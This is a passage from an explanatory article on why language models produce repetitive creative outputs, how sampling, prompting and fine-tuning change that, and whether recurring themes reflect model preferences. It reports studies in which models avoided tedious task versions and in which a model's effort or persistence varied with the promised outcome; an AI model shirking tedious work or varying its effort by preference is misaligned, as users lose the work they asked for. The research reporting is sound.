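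Raising the temperature can also add the wrong kind of variety, since nonsense can increase entropy just as good alternatives can. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text, but the output still didn't match the distribution of that text.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested how temperature affects stories from OLMo checkpoints, using the same triplet test as in their comparison with people. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, how often the judge picked the SFT model's own second story fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. The rate hardly changed for checkpoints that had also gone through preference training, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of the checkpoints. This fits the view that preference training leaves the alternatives too improbable for temperature to recover,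 but they didn't test temperatures above 1.0.

Min-p is a sampling method meant to make high temperatures usable. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. Jiang and colleagues used a fraction of 0.1 at a temperature of 2.0. Fewer sets of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 61.2% of sets were still above 0.8.

Min-p would probably not help a badly collapsed model. If the top token has a probability of 99%, the other tokens share the remaining 1%, and min-p removes them all. Some software applies the temperature first. At a temperature of 2.0, min-p then keeps a token if it was originally at least a hundredth as probable as the top token, so at most one alternative remains.

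Min-p may not raise variety in other models either. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers, who had left out the scores for ordinary sampling, a third of the total. Min-p had a statistically significant advantage in five of 12 comparisons of quality and variety, but in only one after correction for the number of tests. That one was for quality at a temperature of 3.0, where ordinary sampling does badly. In a second round of ratings, min-p led mainly at settings where every method scored lower than at other settings.

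The failure of min-p therefore says little about other remedies, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue in their 2026 critique of the hivemind evidence.

### Rewording the request

The same critique tested prompts instead, rewording the request "Write a metaphor about [topic]" in five ways. One version only added the word "creative". The others asked for an original metaphor without clichés, suggested drawing on an unexpected domain, told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to work out what most language models would write and do something else. Each of the 15 models answered every version 50 times for each of 12 topics.

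The table compares the original request with the strongest rewordings. The first two rows give the effective number of directions in which the embeddings spread out, so a higher number means the answers differ in more ways.

| Measure | Original request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective directions, all models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective directions, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
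| Most common idea, share of classified answers | 48% | 34–35% |
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18–20% |
| Answers the labeling model could not classify | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |

Length doesn't explain the wider spread, because the poet version had the largest gain and the shortest answers. The spread of the embeddings nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, which was not statistically significant. New vocabulary and sentence structure can move embeddings apart even when the comparison stays the same. For example, a poet might replace "time is a river" with "the hours drown us in their current", but both compare time to a river.

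More answers went unclassified after the rewording, so even the fall in the most common idea is uncertain. If every unclassified answer had expressed that idea, its share would have been about 60% both before and after. That is unlikely, but unusual metaphors may be harder to classify, and the labels don't show how many of these answers contained new ideas.

The test on the number of ideas was also weak. Its smallest p-value was 0.39, which is what a sign test gives when a measure rises for eight topics and falls for four. With only 12 topics, the measure would have had to rise for at least ten for the result to be significant. A modest increase in ideas is therefore still possible.

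Variety within each model grew more than the differences between models, and by one measure those differences did not grow at all. A better prompt may therefore not make several models write differently from one another. For example, asking them to avoid the obvious metaphor can lead them all to the same second choice.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on one part of it, originality, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality scores, nearly as much as the choice of model (41%). But each idea is scored separately, so a prompt could raise the scores by producing the same unusual idea every time.

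In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), simulated groups of writers produced more varied metaphors only by becoming less fluent. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave answers about as varied as those they gave after reasoning in English at a temperature of 2.0.

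### Why stories seemed to resist

Thennal D K and Hatzel also had models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories and was told to write one as different from them as possible. A model's own stories became less alike, but models' stories were still much closer to one another than to people's.

These results differ from the metaphor results partly because the measures differ. An embedding score reflects any increase in distance, while a triplet test shows only which of two stories is closer. In the earlier geometric picture of these stories, suppose the models' spread w triples from 0.2 to 0.6 times people's spread v. The average squared distance between two models' stories (2w) rises from 0.4v to 1.2v, but the average squared distance between a model's story and a person's (v + w) also rises, from 1.2v to 1.6v. The other model's story is still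 closer on average, so a large increase in spread can leave most of the judge's choices unchanged.

The tasks also differ in that changing one image can produce a new metaphor, but replacing a story's baker with a lighthouse keeper can leave the plot the same. The triplet test compares whole narratives, so such a substitution should not affect its result. The models in the story experiment also had earlier stories in their context, which can provide a pattern to follow as well as one to avoid. The judge was a small trained model whose judgments matched those of human readers 77% of the time, so the details are less certain than the overall result.

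### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. A request for one joke about coffee becomes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A prompt for stories might be "Write five short stories about a bear. Give each one a probability, and include only stories with a probability below 0.10." The 0.10 limit pushes the model toward less typical answers, and lowering it increases variety further.

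Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, but that which response is most typical depends on the request. A request for one joke gets the stock joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a set that roughly reflects how common different jokes were in pretraining. They tested this with the names of US states. When asked directly for a state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down probabilities for all 50 states, the averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

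In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and larger models gained more. This is good evidence that models can still produce many of the alternatives after assistant training.

A model writing its third joke has the first two in its context, which makes it easier to avoid repeating them. But a list can be varied and still be the same for every user. If the model lists the same five story settings for everyone and each user picks one at random, two users will match 20% of the time, compared with 42% in the original example. If everyone picks the first setting, the list doesn't reduce matches.

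In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the best score of 55 models on the test that asks for ten unrelated words, but one set of 40 lists included "quasar" 39 times. The same words recurred even at a requested temperature of 2.0, though the model may have ignored that setting. Across five pairs of models, assistant training raised the average score for a single list from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97.

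Asking for probabilities may also be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for a list of all the answers, using simple questions with many answers. For up to 50 answers, asking for probabilities changed coverage of the possible answers by −6 to +7 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Versions of the request labeled as system prompts covered 11 to 22 points less than the others, so the placement of the instruction seems to have mattered more than the probabilities.

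Verbalized sampling can lower quality as well. Zhang and colleagues noticed that answers got worse when they asked for too many at once, so they split larger numbers over several requests. *Creative Priming* (2026) asked for eight unlikely answers at a time, and a judge's average score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Results were better when a separately trained model first wrote a creative starting point for each request. That combination had the best balance of quality and variety for all four models tested.

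### Describing answers a model cannot draw

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, by Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026), makes the gap between listing and choosing clearer. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate requests, it always answered A. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

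Raising the temperature could not have fixed this. For some of the distributions tested, the top answer was more than a million times as probable as the next (a difference of 14 in the natural logarithm). Turning that into odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of 14 divided by ln(70/30), or about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

The researchers measured error as the share of probability on the wrong answers. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, even when the prompt named the problem or told the model to reason step by step. Two ways of asking for a description had errors of 0.03.

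In that comparison, the prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model could repeat it. A test with opinion surveys is more convincing. Jang and colleagues had the model answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, one request per person, and compared the totals with real responses. The error was 0.46. When a single request asked the model to estimate how the public had answered, the error was 0.22, so the model could describe the range of opinion more accurately than its separate answers reproduced it.

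Rewording the prompt from one request to the next also helped on five open-ended survey tasks with four smaller models, multiplying the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spaces, punctuation and similar details had almost no effect. In the multiple-choice surveys, varying the phrasing and the order of the options brought the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise.

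A writer can get more varied stories by using a random number generator for choices that a model makes badly, such as the setting. The model could list 50 settings with probabilities, a program could draw one, and the model could then write a story set there.

### Keeping names from repeating

Mozo Quesada and colleagues built a system for varying character names in November 2026. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each set. A program scores each name by how often the model normally uses it or how often it has appeared so far in the current collection, whichever is higher. In the strict version, the program rejects any set containing a name that scores 2% or more, then picks the most probable remaining set.

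A softer version multiplies each set's probability by exp(−λs), where s is the sum of its names' scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a set with a favorite name has a probability of 0.6 and a score of 0.30, and a fresher set has a probability of 0.2 and a score of 0.02. With λ at 10, a program choosing between the two picks the fresher set about 85% of the time.

The researchers compared this with simpler remedies. Telling models to avoid clichéd names made repetition slightly worse in 13 of 20 models. Giving each model a list of its 20 favorite names to avoid worked better, but other names took their place. The table shows the chance that two characters have the same name, divided into the model's old favorites and new names, and the proportion of names that appear in official registers.

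| Method | Match on old favorites | Match on new names | Real names, English | Real names, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% | 43% |
| List of forbidden names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% | 9% |
| Second model as reviewer | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% | 21% |
| Program chooses, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% | 42% |

The forbidden list still cut total repetition from 7.3% to 1.6%. But Gemma began using "Hemlock", and Llama 3.3 70B became more repetitive, writing "Zorvath" 78 times. Similarly, when GPT-4o was asked for random numbers in the study by Jang and colleagues, it chose 42 in 78% of requests, and when told not to, it chose 37 in 52%.

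Part of the strict version's gain is not real variety, because the main count treats "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. About 40% of the names this system chose had more than one part, compared with 3% to 5% without it. When only first names are counted, the match rate is 1.0% instead of 0.4%, barely better than the reviewer's 1.1%.

The strict version uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Three readers compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the strict version's names in six of the eight pairs where they reached a decision, but found the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically significant. The method also changes only the names, so motifs such as the lighthouse keeper can still recur.

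### Training for the right amount of variety

Developers can also change the model itself. Skobelev and colleagues, whose September 2026 work on survey answers came up earlier, found that fine-tuning on human examples can correct too much variety as well as too little. They had four models write programs for problems that people had also solved, then compared the structure of the code. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models' programs varied less than people's, and the two Qwen models' programs varied more. Fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level of variety.

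Their theory explains why fine-tuning can either raise or lower the match rate of a model's answers to bring it closer to people's. The two rates can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 10 percentage points. As fine-tuning reduces the divergence, any large gap has to close, whether the model's rate started above or below people's.

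With about 3,000 examples or more, the method brought all four models within 10% of the human match rate on all three surveys. With fewer, one Qwen model started near the human rate but then repeated answers on one survey 2.2 times as often as people did, before recovering. A model can also reach the right match rate with the wrong mix of answers. Swapping the probabilities of the five story settings, so that "desert" had 60% and "lighthouse" had 4%, would still leave two answers agreeing 42% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues did not test stories, where a fair sample of what people would write is much harder to collect.

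Other training methods are meant to produce variety on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to special tokens, so that changing the token should change the answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce varied samples when asked, and reports that this preserves variety during later training on mathematics and code.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) teaches an assistant when to switch to the freer style of a base model and when to return to following instructions closely. People rated this assistant's writing as more creative than that of ordinary assistant models in 70.3% of comparisons. These ratings suggest that the extra freedom doesn't have to make a text worse, but they don't measure whether different users would get different stories.

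## Judging whether recurring themes show what a model prefers

A person who wrote 20 essays on subjects of their choice and made nearly all of them contemplative would probably enjoy contemplative writing. A language model's most common answer can shift when the request is reworded, and the same pattern in its essays has at least three possible explanations.

A recurring theme may simply be the most probable output for the prompt. It may be a trait of the assistant, the helpful character that developers train the model to play. Or it may reflect a preference of the model itself that stays the same whatever character it plays.

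These explanations make different predictions. If the theme is only a probable output, it should depend heavily on the request, and it should not help anyone predict what the model does in other situations. If it belongs to the assistant, it should also show in the assistant's choices and activities, but change when the model plays someone else. A preference of the model's own should survive that change too. (All three work through token probabilities, since a model has no other way to write. They differ in how far the pattern extends beyond the original prompt.)

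In Parikh's one-word census, the models nearly always answered "oak" when asked for a tree. A person who gives that answer might still prefer to plant a cherry tree. The models were asked only to name a tree, so their answers show which word comes to mind first, not necessarily which tree they like.

Wang and colleagues, who collected the 400 free essays, use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models experience anything. By this definition, a model prefers writing about memory if it reliably chooses to, whether or not it enjoys doing so.

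The definition is reasonable, but writing "oak" doesn't count as a preference under it, because nobody offered a choice between an oak and another tree. The definition is also very broad. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B had to choose between two questions, and it would pick the first of two equally attractive ones about 94% of the time. That bias is a stable disposition to choose, so it fits the definition, but it has nothing to do with the content of the questions.

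### A choice between two questions

The experiment used 200 questions, 20 in each of ten categories, and the same 20 models that wrote the essays. A person selected 180 of the questions from Quora, rejecting any with bad grammar, unclear phrasing or very specialized subjects. These covered nine of the categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments.

The other 20 questions, which Wang and colleagues call the "leisure" questions, came from the models' free writing. For each one, Llama 3.3 70B read an essay and wrote a question that could have prompted it. For an essay about the hidden complexity of fungi, it wrote an all-lowercase question about what makes fungi so special.

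Each model saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories. For each pair, it wrote A or B to show which question it would prefer to answer, then answered that question. Wang and colleagues compare this to economics experiments in which people receive the option they choose, which gives them a reason to choose honestly. The comparison is imperfect, because having to answer the chosen question gives a model that reason only if it already cares which questions it answers. Still, because the models had to answer the questions they chose, the results describe what they do, not just what they say they would do.

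To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, as in preference training, but added a term for the order of the options. If question i has a score βᵢ, the chance that a model picks it when it comes first and question j second is

1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ + α))),

where α measures the model's tendency to pick the first option. Estimating α separately keeps that tendency out of the question scores.

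They then multiplied the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Ignoring the effect of position, a question that is d points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 600-point lead gives a 97% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept came next, followed by troubleshooting. Product recommendations and ethical judgments had strongly negative scores for all 20 models. The gap between a model's highest and lowest categories was typically more than 600 points, so the 97% figure applies to a choice between the most and least favored kinds of question, not between leisure questions and every other kind.

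### Whether training could explain the choice

Wang and colleagues argue that this preference is emergent, meaning that the goals of training do not easily explain it. The models chose abstract reflection over helping someone fix a computer, even though many of them had extensive training on code. Training models to help people might also be expected to make them favor questions that people really ask.

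They make a similar argument from an experiment on tedious work. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically or writing metaphors, then completed the version they chose. Among tasks with the same output length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. A company that sells automation has no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work.

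But training can produce habits that nobody intended, and the recurring lighthouse keepers are probably one of them. In a separate analysis of question features, models tended to avoid questions that were obscene, risked causing harm or called for an unwelcome truth. They favored questions that allowed a very helpful answer. Questions about fungi or stillness have none of those problems, so training for helpful and harmless answers could have made leisure questions attractive as a side effect. This explains their lead over relationship advice better than their lead over concept explanations, which are also mostly harmless.

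The way Llama wrote the leisure questions could also matter, since models tended to choose well-written questions. Of the 514 questions that appeared in any comparison, 494 came from Quora and the other 20 were the leisure questions. Because every machine-written question was about leisure, the experiment can't show whether models chose these questions for their subject or their phrasing.

The researchers tried to make the leisure questions look human. They told Llama to imitate messy, casual Quora posts, and they varied the grammar and capitalization at random. This should have made the leisure questions look less polished than the real ones, since a person had removed real questions with bad grammar. But Llama built each leisure question around a finished essay, so each had a good answer that a model was able to write, which wasn't guaranteed for the questions from Quora.

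A simple control would be to have Llama build questions in the same way from ordinary answers, such as advice about a broken printer. If those questions also beat the real ones, the subject of the leisure questions would not be the main reason for their success.

Leisure questions may also be easier for models because the answers resemble text they already tend to write. A model could then choose these questions for ease rather than interest, as a student might pick the exam question closest to an essay they have practiced. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of research on whether preferences motivate models, similarly suggests that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do.

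Every model saw the same 20 leisure questions, so on average only one of them came from a model's own essays. Researchers could use a larger set to test whether models especially favor questions based on their own writing. If they do, familiarity would likely explain it, although a preference particular to each model could too.

Wang and colleagues did not test base models, so they acknowledge that they can't tell which preferences began in pretraining. Base models already favor some of the metaphors that assistants use, so they could favor these choices too. Researchers could use the public OLMo checkpoints to repeat the experiment after each training stage.

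### Free time with tools

The models' activities were much less alike when they could do more than write. Wang and colleagues gave each of the 20 models 20 free-time sessions of up to ten turns, with a terminal, web search and a tool for opening web pages.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical images, such as the Mandelbrot set (a fractal), or to run Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to simple rules. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often had trouble using the tools and quit early.

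The most common keywords in these sessions included the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life and NASA missions rather than memory or silence. If the essays reflected a general interest in those two themes, some of it should have appeared here too. The contemplative themes therefore seem closely tied to essay writing, as the probable-output explanation predicts.

This doesn't rule out a preference, though. A person can write wistful poems and spend free evenings playing chess, and a terminal is better suited to drawing fractals than to reflecting on silence. Tool use may also have its own default outputs, since a fractal is as standard a choice for a demonstration program as a lighthouse is for a story. A better comparison would use the same prompt wording with and without tools, because only the tool prompt mentioned free time.

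The models also agreed less about practical work than about questions. When they chose between job tasks from nine industry sectors, the median correlation between two models' rankings of the sectors was 0.53, compared with 0.79 for the ten question categories.

### The model and the character it plays

Researchers can test whether preferences belong to the assistant by asking the same model to play someone else. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using a pool of 6,000 tasks that included math problems, real user requests and harmful requests. Most of their detailed results come from Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

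Researchers estimated how strongly a model favored each task from its choices between pairs of tasks. They then trained a probe, which uses a weighted sum of the model's internal activity while it reads a task to predict how much the model favors that task. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores from the model's choices.

When the model played its usual assistant, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe that used only a separate model's embedding of the same conversations still scored the harmless tasks higher. The internal signal therefore seems to track what the current character favors, beyond what could be inferred from the words of the conversation.

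The researchers also changed the signal to test whether this affected the model's choices. When they strengthened it on the text of one task and weakened it on the other, the model picked the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the change, it picked that task about 1% of the time. The method also worked when the model played six other characters, although the researchers had found the signal using only the assistant character.

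Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that all the characters shared. Different characters in Gemma seem to use some of the same internal machinery to rank tasks, but they rank them differently. This supports the view that preferences belong to the character more than it supports the view that they belong to the model. It doesn't show that the character has anything like desires, because a model that only predicts what a character would choose may need the same kind of signal.

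The result may not apply to larger models. Changing the signal had no comparable effect in Qwen 3.5 122B. A probe trained on that model's assistant also revealed almost nothing about the preferences of a version fine-tuned to behave like a sadist.

### Whether models work harder for what they choose

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading models put more effort into getting things they want, as people often do. They had the models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

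In separate conversations, the models' advice about where a user should donate matched their preferences even more closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But asking which recipient a user should support is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. A learned association between a charity and praise could produce both answers.

Performance on an unrelated task is a better test of what a model prefers. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they favored the recipient. In one of them, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model tended to be less accurate when it favored the recipient, and two showed no clear relationship.

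Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, although they tested too few recipients to detect a small one. They think their results probably reflect associations learned in training, not the pursuit of goals.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their writing. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of different animals or enacting different policies. The resulting rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

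The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In one example, a winning essay about bike lanes would save 60 giant pandas. Three language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
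|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a prompt with no outcome.

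A commenter objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt changed the quality of the writing, so the models were not ignoring outcomes altogether. The models may still have treated the two kinds of outcome differently, since they are trained to avoid helping with harm even in a story.

Other studies also found that preferences don't always carry over to new situations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences estimated from direct questions often poorly predicted how models would act in the final round of a game, especially when their own payoff was at stake. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models kept working on a task depended on who would receive a donation for it.

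These studies concern charities, lives and money, so they are only indirect evidence about themes in free writing. But they show that a consistent ranking of choices is not enough to predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman's design could test themes directly by promising the model a chance to write about its usual subjects if its entry won.

### Free writing in a system card

A system card is a report that a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public, describes several tests in which Claude models could choose their own subject or task.

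Anthropic ran 200 conversations for each model in which two copies of the model talked to each other for 30 turns after being told they could act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in less than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's most common topic was uncertainty about its own experience, the main subject of half its conversations.

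Such large changes between models from the same company suggest that these themes depend on the details of training. But the changes don't show whether the themes are preferences, because different models could have different preferences. Anthropic says it is unclear when such patterns count as personalities and when they are only "trained stylistic tendencies". The setting could also have influenced the topic, since two AI models talking to each other have an obvious reason to discuss what being an AI is like.

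Another way to find out what a recurring theme reflects is to vary the tasks in which it appears. Mythos Preview chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, and its favorites included inventing languages and imaginary worlds. When Anthropic changed the tasks, the model's preference was just as strong for inventing musical, mathematical or ecological systems, but much weaker for a language task reduced to a simple vocabulary list. The model seemed to favor tasks mainly for their complexity and novelty, not for their connection to language.

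The same experiment gives some evidence that models don't simply choose whatever seems most helpful. The model's ranking of tasks had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ranking of which tasks were most helpful, but it changed little when Anthropic asked which task the model would find most enjoyable or engaging.

Anthropic measured internal signals associated with emotions in four Claude models. The models tended to choose tasks that produced stronger signals of high-arousal emotions, such as surprise or amazement. Their choices had no consistent relationship with whether the emotions were pleasant, so choosing a task did not clearly mean liking it.

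The card also reports that Mythos Preview often responded with a long serial story when a user repeatedly sent it only the word "hi". One story featured two ducks, a burning candle and a shelf of prime numbers with names such as Gerald and Maureen. *Section 7*, an online summary of this part of the card, lists loneliness and a desire to be heard among the stories' themes. These themes could easily have come from the prompt, because someone who sends the same greeting 100 times resembles a lonely character hoping for an answer.

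### Libraries and mixture-of-experts models

Someone on an online forum read much more into a motif, claiming that mixture-of-experts models write about libraries more often than dense models do because they are more like libraries themselves. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, while a dense model uses its whole network every time.

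The evidence comes from 1,610 AI agents running on 54 models. Each agent described the prompt it would most want to receive purely for its own enjoyment. Among models with a known architecture, libraries appeared in 27% of answers from mixture-of-experts models and 16.3% from dense ones.

The difference in the counts may be real, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from 1,610 answers, because agents running on the same model are not independent. Comparing whole models gives a p-value of 0.025. Libraries also stood out because they kept appearing in the answers, and many other images might have done the same. Someone who tested 20 themes unrelated to each other or to architecture would have a 40% chance of finding at least one p-value that low.

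Models with different architectures also differ in company, training data and release date. Leaving out the DeepSeek models hardly changed the result, but this rules out only one possible source of the difference. A fairer test would train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data.

Even a reliable difference would not support the explanation. The network's resemblance to a library is a metaphor, and a hospital with many specialists or an office with many departments would fit just as well. The explanation would also need a mechanism by which a network's arrangement could lead a model to write about buildings that resemble it, and the counts are not evidence of one.

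The agents who wrote about libraries also reported more complex thinking and a stronger sense of agency, but those reports are generated text too. A character who dreams of endless archives is likely to describe its own mind as complex, regardless of what kind of network generates the text.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

No single test can settle what a theme means, but the three explanations predict different combinations of results.

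| Test | Only a probable output | Trait of the assistant | Preference of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for free writing in another format | Theme often disappears | Theme tends to remain | Theme tends to remain |
| Offer the theme against an equally easy task | No consistent choice | Assistant chooses the theme | Model chooses the theme |
| Repeat the offer with other characters | No consistent choice | Choice depends on the character | Most characters choose the theme |
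| Make the theme require more work | No stable limit | Assistant accepts some extra work | Most characters accept some extra work |

The hardest part is matching the tasks for difficulty. With an open model, researchers could calculate the probability the model assigns to its own answer to each question, then compare only questions whose answers are about equally probable. If the model no longer chose leisure questions more often, ease would explain most of their earlier advantage.

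Researchers could ask one model to answer the free-writing prompt as a retired accountant, a sports commentator and a villain. If few of these essays were contemplative, the contemplative habit would belong mostly to the assistant character. A theme that remained in every character's essays might be the model's own preference or a general writing habit, so researchers should also have each character choose between tasks.

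The experiment on tedious work suggests a way to measure how strong a preference is. Researchers could let a model choose between writing a 200-word piece on a plain subject and a longer one on its usual theme, then increase the length of the themed piece until the model switches to the plain one. If the theme matters to the choice, the model should switch at about the same length however the offer is worded.

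Researchers could also create a new theme by fine-tuning an open model on several thousand free-topic essays about bridges, with no choices between tasks in the training data. They could then have the model choose between questions about bridges and questions about other subjects. If it began choosing bridges, learning to write about a subject would be enough to produce a "preference" for it, and the leisure result would need no deeper explanation. If it wrote about bridges but did not choose questions about them, the models' strong tendency to choose leisure questions would be harder to dismiss as a writing habit.
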